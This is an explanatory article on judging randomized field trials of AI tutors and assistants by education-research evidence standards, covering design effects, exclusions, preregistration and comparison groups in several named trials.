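# Field trials of AI's effects on users, judged by the evidence standards of education research

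## What these trials ask and where the standards come from

A field trial of an AI system is a study of the system where people would ordinarily use it, for example a chatbot tutor in a school's mathematics lessons, a drafting assistant in an office, or a general-purpose assistant on people's own phones. Researchers run such trials to learn whether the system leaves people better or worse off. Education researchers have asked the same question about textbooks, software and teaching methods for decades, and since 2002 the What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), a US Department of Education programme, has judged the evidence from their studies. Its current rules are in version 5.0 of its *Procedures and Standards Handbook* (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022), which runs to more than 200 pages and dates from August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

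### What a trial compares

Suppose a school gives its students an AI tutor in September, and by May their average mark on a mathematics test has risen from 60 to 68. Ordinary lessons would have taught them something too, so the tutor's effect is the difference between 68 and the average the same students would have reached in May without it. The school would see the same eight-point rise whether the tutor added two points, because they would have reached 66 anyway, or took away two, because they would have reached 70. Nobody can observe what they would have scored without the tutor, because they did have it. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the tool and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

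Usage figures can't replace a measure of learning, because a login count is the same whether people open the tool to check their reasoning or to copy answers. In satisfaction surveys, people may overstate how much they like an AI tool in order to seem at ease with technology, a risk listed in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026), a set of rules from a group of AI researchers. Even honest answers can mislead. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in schools, found that AI tools can lighten students' mental load and make learning more pleasant, sometimes at the expense of deeper thinking.

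Before-and-after gains are better evidence, since they at least rest on a test. But people improve with practice, whatever tool they have. And if a manager gives an AI assistant to the employees with the worst results last quarter, their results will probably improve next quarter with or without it, because very low results are partly bad luck, which rarely repeats (statisticians call this regression to the mean). The What Works Clearinghouse will not review a study that only compares one group before and after, and notes that such a study would always receive the lowest rating if it did.

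A randomized controlled trial (RCT) uses a comparison group's marks to estimate what students would have scored without the tutor, which can't be observed directly. Researchers might recruit 400 students and randomly choose 200 to be offered the tutor. The other 200 continue with business as usual, which may include using chatbots on their own. Because the groups are chosen at random, they differ at the start only by chance, both in test scores and in motivation, home life and earlier experience with AI. These chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. If the second group averages 66 in May, that is a fair estimate of what the first group would have averaged without the offer. If the first group averages 68, the estimated effect of the tutor is two points.

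Researchers often cannot sensibly randomize individuals. A teacher can hardly plan lessons around an AI tutor for only half the class, and an employee with an AI tool may share its output with colleagues who were supposed to work without it. In a cluster trial, researchers randomize whole classes, schools or teams and still measure the individuals in them. This makes the results less precise. Students who share a teacher have a good deal in common, so 400 students in 16 classes provide less information than 400 students randomized individually.

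Some people who are offered a tool never use it. Suppose that only 80 of the 200 students offered the tutor ever open it, and that it raises their marks by five points. The intention-to-treat estimate compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, including students who never used the tutor, so it averages a five-point gain for 80 students with no gain for the other 120, which gives two points. Researchers include the non-users because the 80 chose to use the tutor and are probably keener, so comparing only them with the whole of the other group would mix the effect of keenness with the effect of the tutor. The intention-to-treat estimate also measures what a school or an employer usually needs to know, the effect of offering the tool, since they can rarely make anyone use it. With further assumptions, researchers can also estimate the complier effect, which is the effect on people who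 use the tool because they were assigned to it.

A difference of two points means little to somebody who does not know the test. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. They call the result the effect size. If the SD is 10 points, a two-point difference is an effect size of 0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile.

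### The WWC's ratings

The Department of Education founded the WWC to help schools, districts and states find the "scientifically based research" that the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required. The WWC reviews other researchers' public studies and does not run trials itself. Its reviewers must pass an exam on the rules, and they give each eligible finding one of three ratings.

A finding *meets WWC standards without reservations* when it comes from a strong, well-executed design, which gives the highest confidence that the tool caused the effect. It *meets WWC standards with reservations* when the design or its execution means that something else could have caused the effect. It *does not meet WWC standards* when the study offers too little evidence that the tool was the cause. The way the groups were formed limits how high a finding can be rated, even if the rest of the study is strong.

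| Design | What decides who gets the tool, and when | Highest possible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized controlled trial | Chance | Without reservations |
| Regression discontinuity design | A cut-off on an earlier score; for example, every student below 50 on a pretest gets the AI tutor | Without reservations |
| Single-case design | The researchers, who choose when each of a handful of participants gets the tool and measure each one repeatedly | Without reservations |
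| Quasi-experiment | Anything else, such as a teacher's referral or a school's own decision to buy | With reservations |

The standards cap the rating of quasi-experiments because researchers cannot be sure that the comparison group's scores match what the tool's users would have scored without it. Researchers can show that schools which bought an AI tutor resembled schools which did not on pretest scores and anything else they measured. But the schools may still differ in ways nobody measured. For example, a school may have bought the tutor because it had an energetic head teacher. In a regression discontinuity design, by contrast, researchers know exactly what decided who got the tool, and students just below the cut-off differ little from those just above it.

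Many studies receive a lower rating than their design allows. A reviewer first checks the outcome measure, which must be reliable, appear to measure what the researchers claim, work the same way in both groups and not favour either one. Next the reviewer looks for confounding factors, which are shared by everyone in one group and no one in the other. A pilot in which one school adopts an AI tutor and two neighbouring schools do not will fail this check even with a thousand students, because no analysis can separate the tutor's effect from the effects of everything else particular to that school. An RCT can also drop to the middle rating if too many participants leave before the final test.

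The top rating concerns whether a study can show cause and effect, not whether the effect was large, lasting or worth the money. The WWC sets no minimum sample size or duration, so a twenty-minute experiment with a chatbot could in principle earn the top rating. Registering the analysis plan in advance and reporting costs belong to a separate set of principles for education research and are not part of the ratings.

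The WWC also reviews only studies of learners and educators, most of whom must live in the United States, Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand or the United Kingdom. A trial of an AI tutor in Brazil is therefore ineligible, however good it is, and so is a trial with call-centre workers. These rules limit the programme's remit, but the reasoning behind its ratings applies equally well to both trials.

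### Tiers and padlocks

The WWC rates effectiveness separately, because a research rating does not show whether the tool worked. Since 2019 it has tied the effectiveness rating to the evidence tiers of the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA) of 2015, a federal education law. Tier 1 means strong evidence, Tier 2 moderate and Tier 3 promising. To assign a tier, the WWC considers the direction and statistical significance of the average effect, the research rating, and whether the sample was large and spread over several sites. It uses Tier 4 only in its practice guides, which are handbooks for teachers, for recommendations that have a rationale but lack the evidence needed for a higher tier.

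Tiers 1 to 3 are grades of favourable evidence. An excellent trial that finds no clear effect earns the highest research rating but no tier, and the WWC records its result as "uncertain effects". If such a trial finds harm, the WWC records "negative effects". An official who consults only a list of tools with tiers will therefore never see the tools that rigorous trials found harmful, or learn how many trials found no clear effect.

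In England, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays independent evaluators to run trials in English schools, scores the security of each trial's main result from zero to five padlocks, whatever the direction of the result. The score depends on the design, attrition and the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a trial of that size would usually find. The weakest of the three sets the starting score, and reviewers can then remove padlocks for other threats to the result. The Foundation's system differs most clearly from the WWC's in how it treats small trials. A small, well-run RCT can meet WWC standards without reservations, but the Foundation would give it few padlocks, because a trial too small to find a plausible effect is weak evidence even when nothing went wrong. A small trial of an AI tool that finds "no significant harm" may likewise have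 had little chance of finding any.

### Rules from AI researchers

Most evaluation of AI systems involves no users. Developers score a model's outputs on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and a high score does not show that people who use the model will do better at anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is an attempt to bring randomized controlled trials into this field with common rules, in the form of 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's standard 2002 textbook on experiments. They concern whether the outcome measures the ability in question, whether access to AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, and whether the statistics support the claim. The fifth is that outsiders should be able to see what the researchers did and repeat it.

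Much of this overlaps with education research. The intention-to-treat estimate is the main result, and the complier effect is a check on it. The guidelines are stricter than usual about statistical proof. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the tool had no effect, falls below 0.05. For a novel claim about AI, the guidelines lower the threshold to 0.005, on the argument that early false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 SD, an RCT that randomizes individuals needs about 175 people in each group at the usual threshold and about 296 at the stricter one. The stricter threshold screens out false claims of benefit, but in a trial of a given size it also leaves more real harms unproven.

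The larger difference is in hazards that the WWC's rules were not written to address. Under the AI guidelines, researchers should use the same version of the model throughout the trial, because a developer can update it without notice. They should monitor whether the comparison group is using AI, and give that group the same interface with the AI features switched off. They should also name possible harms in advance, including loss of skill and over-reliance, disclose any support from the company whose product is on trial, and register the analysis plan before collecting data.

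In other respects the WWC's rules are firmer. They set numerical limits on attrition, whereas the AI guidelines let researchers choose their own thresholds in advance, and they require someone outside the study to rate it. The WWC has also revised its standards repeatedly over two decades of use. The AI guidelines are new, and they state that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They call for expert review and pilot testing before anyone relies on the framework to design studies or inform policy. For now, the AI guidelines are best used to identify what can go wrong in an AI trial in particular, and the WWC's standards to judge how much a given flaw should count.

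### The present state of the WWC

In 2024 the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the Department of Education, was preparing to speed up the WWC, which it runs. Matthew Soldner, its acting director, told Education Week (2024) that the Institute would make regular, rapid scans of existing research, partly to find gaps in areas such as AI-based tools. The Trump administration then cut the Institute to a fraction of its size.

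The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the cuts in *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026. It found that 170 of the Institute's 192 staff left between January 2025 and January 2026, most of them through layoffs. From February 2025 the Department also ended 108 of the Institute's contracts without consulting its acting director. The Department had determined that 20 people were enough to meet the Institute's legal duties, but GAO found that neither the Department nor the Institute had produced any analysis to support that figure. The Institute began to rebuild in September 2025. It has hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had laid off. It has also advertised at least 12 more posts and reinstated some of the contracts. It still has no strategic plan, and the post of commissioner at the centre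 that publishes the WWC's handbook has been vacant since July 2025.

The WWC lost contracts in the first round of cancellations, according to people familiar with its work cited in Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). One of those contracts, worth $23.3 million, would have paid the research company Abt Associates to advise evaluators of federally funded projects on their studies. It began on 15 January 2025 and ended on 10 February, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*.

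The What Works Clearinghouse remained open. Under its *Study Review Protocol* (2025), issued that November, reviewers still apply the 2022 handbook, and some are trying out large language models to help with reviews. On 5 February 2026, the Institute of Education Sciences announced 271 new study reviews since October in *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026).

The WWC's future scope is undecided. Later the same month, the Department published recommendations from Amber Northern, who had examined the Institute for it. One was to narrow the WWC to practice guides and similar tools for educators. The Department did not commit to any of the recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026). If it does narrow the WWC in this way, the WWC may stop rating individual trials. A new trial of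 an AI tutor would then have no federal reviewer, though anyone could still apply the handbook to it.

### How much evidence there is

Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University have applied the WWC's criteria to research on AI. In October 2025, the repository they used held more than 800 papers relevant to AI in primary and secondary schools. A language model picked out the papers that seemed to offer strong causal evidence by the WWC's criteria, and researchers then read each one. They kept 20, none of which studied students in American schools. Much of the research involved people over 18, took place outside the United States, and measured short-term results under artificial conditions, such as a single 20-minute session.

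Pooling the weaker papers does not make up for this. Several recent meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, report favorable results for AI in education, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a critical review has since found them fatally flawed. Vendors have added little evidence. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) describes a review by EdReports, a nonprofit that evaluates teaching materials, of 10 companies that had built AI features into their materials. Only one could offer third-party evidence that the features improved results.

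Even so, the number of causal studies is rising fast. In a November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford SCALE counted 52 papers in their repository, 32 more than in March. The repository consists mostly of preprints and excludes rule-based tutoring programs that predate large language models, as well as trials with workers or the general public. The 52 papers also include quasi-experiments, which cannot earn the WWC's top rating. Research on tools for students has grown faster than research on tools for teachers, and five of the new student studies took place in American schools.

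## Random assignment and how it is broken

In a valid random assignment, chance alone decides who gets the tool. The What Works Clearinghouse also requires that every student, class or school in the draw has some chance of landing in either group. A computer's random number generator can meet both conditions. Sorting students by surname, birthday or class schedule cannot, because these are connected with other parts of students' lives. For example, students may take the 8 a.m. class because they work in the afternoon.

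Random assignment doesn't require even odds. A district that wants many classes to have an AI tutor can choose two-thirds of them by lot. Researchers also often sort similar classes into blocks and draw lots within each block, so that chance can't put all the statistics classes in one group. Liu, Sweet and colleagues did this at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (2026). According to Bartanen's *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), they matched instructors who taught the same or similar courses before drawing lots.

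A trial that recruits only volunteers can still compare its groups fairly if it assigns people at random after they volunteer, because both groups then consist of volunteers. Assignment is no longer random when participants choose whether to use the tool. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), students chose whether to use ChatGPT on the first assignment. In the survey before that assignment, 92% of the ChatGPT group already had the right idea of the concept involved, compared with 20% of the other group. Because the groups differed so much at the start, a later difference in understanding is weak evidence of ChatGPT's effect.

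Even properly conducted random assignment sometimes produces lopsided groups. The WWC does not penalize a trial for this, because the usual calculations of statistical uncertainty already account for chance imbalances. Researchers may also repeat the assignment until the groups are similar, but only if they decide beforehand how similar the groups must be and follow a published method.

### Four ways to spoil a fair draw

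Random assignment usually breaks down after the draw, often when researchers decide whose results to analyse. The WWC lists four such errors and calls a trial compromised if it has any of them. It then reviews the trial as a quasi-experiment, so the highest rating it can get is "with reservations". To get even that rating, the researchers must show that the groups they compared started out no more than 0.25 SD apart on a relevant measure, such as a pretest.

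One error is to analyse people or classes that were never randomly assigned. Suppose 20 schools draw lots for an AI tutor, one of the winners pulls out, and the district gives its licences to a school outside the draw that had asked for them. That school could never have landed in the comparison group, and it probably asked because somebody there was keen. It can use the tutor, but the researchers must leave its scores out. The rule is less strict for individual students who join a class after the class has drawn lots. They do not compromise the trial, but the WWC withholds its top rating if the analysis includes them, since they may have picked the class for its AI.

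Another error is to ignore differences in students' odds of being assigned to the treatment. Suppose a university runs a trial of an AI tutor on two campuses with 100 students each. Students on the north campus average 80 on the final exam, students on the south campus average 60, and the tutor has no effect. The university randomly assigns the tutor to 70 students in the north and 30 in the south. The 100 students with the tutor then average 74, and the 100 without it average 66. The tutor seems to add eight points only because more of the stronger students got it. Comparing students within each campus, and then combining the two results, gives the correct answer of zero.

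Researchers can also compromise a trial by moving people between groups after random assignment. For example, a teacher might be assigned an AI tutor but never use it, and the researchers might then count her class in the comparison group because it had no AI. If teachers who don't use the tutor tend to be overstretched, their students may score below average because of that. Moving those students takes low scores out of the tutor group and adds them to the comparison group, which makes the tutor look better than it is.

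*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses a sounder way to handle people who don't do as assigned. Its main results are intention-to-treat estimates. A separate analysis uses instrumental variables to estimate the complier effect, relying only on differences in use that random assignment created. In the simplest case, researchers divide the difference in scores between the groups by the difference in use. If 40% of one group and nobody in the other uses a tutor, a two-point difference in scores implies an effect on users of 2 ÷ 0.4, or five points. This works only if the offer affects scores through use of the tutor alone.

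The last of the four errors is to leave people out for a reason that the tool, or the offer of it, could have influenced. Developers often do this by reporting results only for students who completed, say, ten sessions. Suppose 100 students get a tutor that again has no effect. The 50 who complete ten sessions are the more diligent half and average 74, while the other 50 average 66. The whole group averages 70, and so does the comparison group. Dropping the less diligent half makes the tutor seem to raise scores by four points. The comparison group has just as many less diligent students, but they stay in its average because they had no sessions to complete. Researchers may still exclude students for something fixed before the tool was introduced, such as their grade level, if they apply the same rule to both groups.

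### One class in each group

Suppose a class with an AI tutor scores five points higher than a class without one. Those five points combine the tutor's effect with every other difference between the two classes, such as the teacher, the hour, the room, or a few students who liven up or disrupt the lessons. With only one class in each group, researchers can't judge whether five points is more than the usual variation between classes. They would need several classes in each group to see how much classes in the same group differ.

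This is why a pilot in a single school fails the WWC's review. So does a study in which one group has only one teacher or class, unless that teacher or class is also in the other group. Single units are the most common confounding factor that reviewers find, and they are common in studies of AI too. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), one section of a course received nine short demonstrations of AI from its regular instructor, and the other sections received none. Any difference in marks could come from the demonstrations, the instructor or the students in that section.

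Two classes taught by the same instructor can still differ in ways that affect the results. In *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield compared two sections of an economics course with the same instructor, assignments and exams. According to UMass Amherst, where the course took place, the instructor encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI and barred the 28 in the other from using it. The study found no measurable effect on exam scores. The AI section did better on in-class quizzes and reported higher attendance, and Rojas, in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, suggests that AI may have freed up students' time and effort for class. But the AI section met in the afternoon and the other in the morning, and students may find it easier to attend in the afternoon. Rojas also points out that 57 students are too few to detect a modest effect. Adding students to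 the two sections would help with that, but it wouldn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the time of day.

Random assignment does not help either if each group still has only one class. Instructors at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse built a tutor called Macro Buddy and tested it on 140 students in four sections of a macroeconomics course. They reported in Fortune (2026) that students who used the tutor and talked problems over with classmates got higher exam scores than students who worked alone without it. American Science's *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason* explains that the instructors randomly assigned the sections after the first exam, one to each combination of tutor or no tutor and group or individual work. Differences between the sections would average out over many such assignments, but the instructors made only one. The first exam could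 show whether the sections started at the same level, but other events in a single section over the following weeks could still have affected its scores.

Researchers can often randomize students within classes instead. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 759 business students in ten sections of a strategy course. Each student was randomly assigned to prepare with AI for two of ten case discussions. In any one discussion, students with and without the assignment shared a room and an instructor, so neither the room nor the instructor could explain a difference between them. The weakness of this design is that students influence one another. If those who prepared with AI dominate the discussion, they may change how much the others speak.

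### How much information a class provides

When researchers randomize many whole classes, they can interpret the results, but their estimates are less precise than if they had randomized the same number of students individually. The loss of precision depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes. If ρ is 0, students in the same class are no more alike than students from different classes, and if it is 1, everyone in a class gets the same score, so testing a second student adds no information.

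The loss of precision follows from the variance of a class average. If individual scores have variance σ², the average of m unrelated students has variance σ²/m. If the students share a class, differences between classes contribute ρσ² however many students there are, and differences within the class contribute (1 − ρ)σ²/m. Adding these two and dividing by σ²/m gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

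Dividing the number of students by the design effect gives the number of individually randomized students who would provide about as much information. When a study does not report ρ, the WWC assumes 0.20 for achievement and 0.10 for other outcomes, based on past research in education.

A trial with 2,400 students in 30 classes, roughly the size of the Maryland trial, averages 80 students per class, so its design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.20 = 16.8. It is about as informative as a trial that randomized 2,400 ÷ 16.8 ≈ 143 students individually. If half the students get the tool, the 95% margin of error on the effect is about ±0.33 SD, compared with ±0.08 SD if all 2,400 were randomized individually.

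Larger classes barely help. With 160 students in each of the 30 classes, the trial would test 4,800 people but be only as precise as one that randomly assigned 146 students individually. However large the classes grew, that number could never exceed 150, which is 30 classes divided by the intraclass correlation of 0.20. Splitting 4,800 students into 60 classes of 80 would raise it to 286. A company's claim to have tested its tutor on thousands of students therefore means little until one knows how many classes or schools were randomly assigned.

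Researchers who analyse such a trial as if they had randomized students will often find effects that are not there. In the example, the true standard error is about four times the one they would calculate, so a useless tutor would show a "statistically significant" benefit or harm about 63% of the time instead of 5%. The WWC corrects for this even when the researchers did not.

Adjusting for scores from before the trial recovers some of the lost precision, because those scores explain part of the difference between classes. In the handbook's example of 80 students in eight classes, the standard error of the effect is 0.22 SD if students are randomized individually and 0.37 SD if classes are randomized. The adjustment lowers the second figure to 0.29 SD.

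### The trial at 19 universities

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest trial of AI in university teaching. The trial followed 7,200 students over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Seventeen of the universities are in the United States, one is in Hong Kong and one is in India. The 55 classes, each a particular course taught by a particular instructor, covered applied subjects such as statistics, data analytics and supply chains.

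Each instructor proposed an AI tool for their own course instead of using a standard one. Simply allowing ChatGPT did not qualify. The researchers catalogued the tools in 30 treatment classes. Of these, 25 had assistants that explained course material and logistics, 19 had coaches that asked guiding questions without giving away the answer, and 18 had tutors for practice and exam revision. In some classes, students interviewed a simulated client or defended a recommendation to a demanding executive. Most classes combined several of these uses.

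Before the draw, instructors also chose how they would measure learning, engagement and satisfaction. The researchers then put classes into blocks by subject and level, usually two or three to a block, and drew lots within each block. Of the 50 classes that entered this way, 29 introduced their AI at once and 21 waited at least a term. The researchers randomized whole classes so that every student in a class would have the same access.

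Each instructor also supplied results from earlier terms of the same course, which allowed the researchers to use a method called difference-in-differences. If a class with AI averages four points above its own earlier terms, and a class still waiting averages one point above its earlier terms, the estimated effect is three points. This removes lasting differences between courses and instructors, and also anything that shifted scores everywhere in a given term. The full regression has the form:

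score = class effect + term effect + β₀ × (AI introduced this term) + β₁ × (AI introduced earlier) + error

β₀ is the main result. The researchers measured scores in standard deviations within each class, since a point on one instructor's exam is not the same as a point on another's.

The estimated gain in exam scores was 0.26 SD using class averages (95% CI 0.02 to 0.51, p = 0.038) and 0.32 SD using individual students' records (95% CI 0.06 to 0.59, p = 0.019). Students took the exams in person, under supervision and without access to AI. Most exams were on paper, and the others used surveillance software or restricted computers to enforce the ban. The estimated effects on engagement and satisfaction were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

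Li and colleagues conclude that AI helps when instructors design it themselves, and contrast their result with trials that found harm from generic or centrally designed tools. Their trial did not test that contrast, because it randomly assigned classes to instructor-designed AI or to no new AI for the time being, and none to a generic chatbot. Their explanation may well be right, but it rests on comparing trials that had different students, courses and exams.

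### Who was left out of the result

The trial covered 67 class-terms (one class in one term) across 55 classes. The analysis of learning includes 44 of those class-terms and excludes 23. The reasons for the exclusions matter more than their number, because some reasons could apply more often to classes with AI than to classes without it.

| Reason for exclusion | Class-terms | Students | Could having the AI affect it? |
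|---|---|---|---|
| Exams where students could have used AI | 10 | 869 | Only if instructors changed their exams after the draw |
| Major change to curriculum or assessment | 6 | 972 | Yes |
| Change of instructor | 4 | 383 | Probably not |
| Little or no use of the planned AI | 2 | 186 | Yes; only treatment classes can fail this test |
| Class never went through the draw, by mistake | 1 | 22 | No; the researchers had to leave it out |

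Dropping the two class-terms with little or no AI is clearly the error that the WWC illustrates with schools dropped for poor implementation. One instructor found the AI's answers too inaccurate and had no time to fix them. The other did not properly tell students that the AI existed. Classes still waiting for their AI could not be dropped for either reason, though some of their instructors were probably just as short of time. Under the WWC's rules, dropping the two class-terms compromises the main estimates, which can then receive at most the middle rating.

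Li and colleagues reply that their main regression cannot accommodate classes that ignored their assignment, but that they also ran two instrumental-variable versions that include both class-terms. These versions use the random draw to predict which classes introduced AI, then estimate the effect from that prediction. They gave similar results. This is a good answer, because the WWC accepts such estimates when people do not follow their assignment, and here they bring back the excluded class-terms. Dropping the two class-terms therefore probably changed the result little, and the instrumental-variable estimates deserve more weight than the headline ones.

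Consent affects the class-level and student-level headline figures differently. Under the ethics rules, instructors removed individual scores for students who did not agree to share their data, but only in classes that were using the AI. On average, 79.4% of students in a class agreed, and in a quarter of classes 60% or fewer did. The student-level analysis therefore compares consenting students in AI classes with all students in waiting classes and in earlier terms. This difference is not visible in the list of trial participants, which gives 4,768 students for both analyses, but with earlier terms included, the class-level analysis covers 10,471 students and the student-level analysis covers 9,202.

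The student-level estimate is inflated if students who agree to share their data are also better students. With 79.4% consenting, a gap of about 0.29 SD between students who agreed and students who refused would raise the average by 0.06 SD, the whole difference between the two headline figures. A gap of that size would not be surprising. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk and offer the class-level analysis as the remedy, since instructors supplied class averages that include everyone. The class-level estimate of 0.26 SD is therefore the better one to quote.

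This estimate is also the more fragile of the two. The researchers calculated its standard error as if the results for each class in each term were independent. But they randomly assigned whole classes, and sometimes sets of classes, because they put instructors who taught the same course at the same university into the same group. Results from the same class in successive terms, or from classes that share a syllabus, may be correlated. If they are, the true standard error is larger than the reported one, and an increase of less than a tenth would be enough for the confidence interval to include zero.

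The comparison is also only partly randomized. All the waiting instructors introduced their AI the next time they taught, and the regression counts those terms as newly treated. By then, some of the classes still waiting had joined the trial in a later semester. The draw determined who went first within a block, but instructors' availability and the pace of recruitment determined which semester a class joined. To make classes that joined in different semesters comparable, the researchers rely on the earlier-term results.

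### What preregistration protects

Li and colleagues had not originally planned the largest group of exclusions, the ten class-terms with exams where students could have used AI. They say that they had not anticipated the problem, and that AI help during an exam would raise scores without any learning. The rule makes sense, and it probably removed classes from both groups for reasons unrelated to the AI, since instructors chose their measures before random assignment. But a reader can't know whether the researchers would have added the rule if the first results had gone the other way.

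Preregistration is meant to settle that kind of doubt. Researchers deposit a dated plan in a public archive, ideally before they collect any data, and state what they will measure, whom they will include and how they will calculate the result. Without a plan, they can try several analyses and report the one that came out best, perhaps without noticing. If they test a useless tool on ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 0.05 level. If a registered plan names one main outcome, readers can see when the study has switched to another.

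Li and colleagues registered their trial on 28 February 2025 and amended the plan three times. The original plan only outlined the regression. They added the details in August 2025, after the trial's first semester had ended, but say they did so before analysing the data. The last amendment, made in August 2026 after the final semester, added the simpler of the two instrumental-variable methods. They never registered the regression behind the headline figures or the analysis of class averages.

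The student-level analysis is closer to the plan, but the class-level figure is preferable because it avoids the consent problem. The class-level analysis applies almost the same calculation to a more complete set of students and gives a smaller effect. It was not in the plan, which is a reason to examine it more closely, but the researchers say openly that they did not register it.

Registering a plan in advance does not correct mistakes in it. The registered protocol included a rule for dropping classes after a major change to the curriculum or assessment, but an instructor who has just built an AI tutor may have more reason to rewrite an exam than one who is still waiting. If so, the rule removes more classes from the tutor group than from the waiting group. Even if the instructors in Wisconsin had registered every detail of the Macro Buddy study, it would still have had only one section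 in each group.

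## What the comparison group receives

A randomized trial measures the difference between two groups, so its result depends as much on what the comparison group does as on the tool. Suppose the same students would average 70 on a test after a term with an AI tutor, 62 with no extra teaching, 70 with ordinary practice software and 73 with a good human tutor. Flawless trials of the AI tutor could then find a gain of eight points, no effect or a loss of three, depending on which alternative the comparison group received.

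Each student now has more than two potential outcomes, which we can write as Y(AI), Y(software) and Y(none). The effect of the tutor against no extra teaching then splits into two parts:

Y(AI) − Y(none) = [Y(AI) − Y(software)] + [Y(software) − Y(none)]

In the example, practice software without any AI would have produced all eight points. A trial whose comparison group receives nothing estimates the tutor's total effect but can't show how much of it comes from the AI.

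The right comparison depends on the decision a district faces. A district with no tutoring needs a trial in which the comparison group receives none, while a district that already pays for practice software needs one that compares the AI tool with that software.

| Comparison group | Decision that the result informs | What may differ besides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No extra teaching | Whether to start the programme | Extra time, staff, equipment and attention |
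| A human teacher or tutor | Whether AI could do some of the teaching | Place, pace, company and materials |
| The same software without AI | Whether to pay for the AI feature | Little, if researchers match the rest |
| People free to use public chatbots | Whether to provide this tool as well | How much AI each group uses, and which kind |

### Extra lessons that include AI

The World Bank's trial in Nigeria compared students in an after-school AI programme with students who got no extra teaching. First-year senior secondary students at nine public schools in Benin City could sign up for the programme's English sessions, and 52% of those eligible did. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, who report the trial in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, drew participants at random from these volunteers, and the rest formed the comparison group. The participants, who numbered 800 according to Vota (2025),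 went to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. The sessions took place in computer labs, where teachers guided students through exercises with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot running on GPT-4. The programme raised scores by 0.31 SD on a test that covered AI and digital skills as well as English.

Participants therefore got 18 extra hours of English, a teacher's attention after school, time on a computer and a chatbot. The 0.31 SD is the combined effect of these. If the same teachers had spent those hours on reading and conversation and raised scores by 0.20 SD, Copilot would account for 0.11 SD. If they had raised scores by 0.40 SD, the chatbot would have made the sessions less effective. The trial's result is compatible with both cases. This uncertainty matters little to an education ministry deciding whether to run the same programme, but much more to one deciding whether its existing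 after-school classes need AI.

Researchers could separate the two with a third group that attends the same sessions without the chatbot. Ma, Fairlie and colleagues (2024) did this for an older generation of software in *Isolating the “Tech” from EdTech*, a trial with more than 4,000 students in 352 Chinese classes. Some classes got extra practice on a computer, some got it with pencil and paper, and some got none. Across all students, the researchers found no clear effect on test scores from either the software programme or the technology itself. Boys in the software programme did score higher than boys who got no extra practice, but the researchers found no evidence that they did better than boys who used pencil and paper. Students' grades showed the same pattern. Without the pencil-and-paper group, researchers would have attributed those gains to the computer.

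Newer trials of chatbots can have the same problem. In *Learning with Machines*, a trial registered in July 2026, students in rural Chinese middle schools have daily two-hour structured sessions with the chatbot Doubao. Unless the comparison students also get two hours of equally structured work each day, a gain could come from the structured time alone.

### AI against a human teacher

In the Harvard physics trial, the comparison group attended a live class in which students worked on problems together before the instructor gave feedback, a method called active learning. In the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, described the course as already “very, very well taught”.

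In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) had half of the course's 194 students take a lesson on surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the other half took it in class. The following week the halves swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. In this crossover design, each student was due to have one lesson of each kind, so a keen or gifted student would raise the averages for both.

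Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 points beforehand, 4.5 after the AI lesson (142 scores) and 3.5 after the class (174 scores). Adjusted for prior physics knowledge and several other factors, the AI lesson's advantage was 0.63 SD. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, while the class allowed about 60 minutes for learning.

The researchers first reported that students learned “more than twice as much” with the AI. That figure is the ratio of the two median gains, 1.75 points and 0.75 points. Because the smaller gain is so close to zero, a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. If the median score after the class had been half a point higher, the ratio would have been 1.4. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), the version published in *Scientific Reports*, says only “significantly more” in its abstract.

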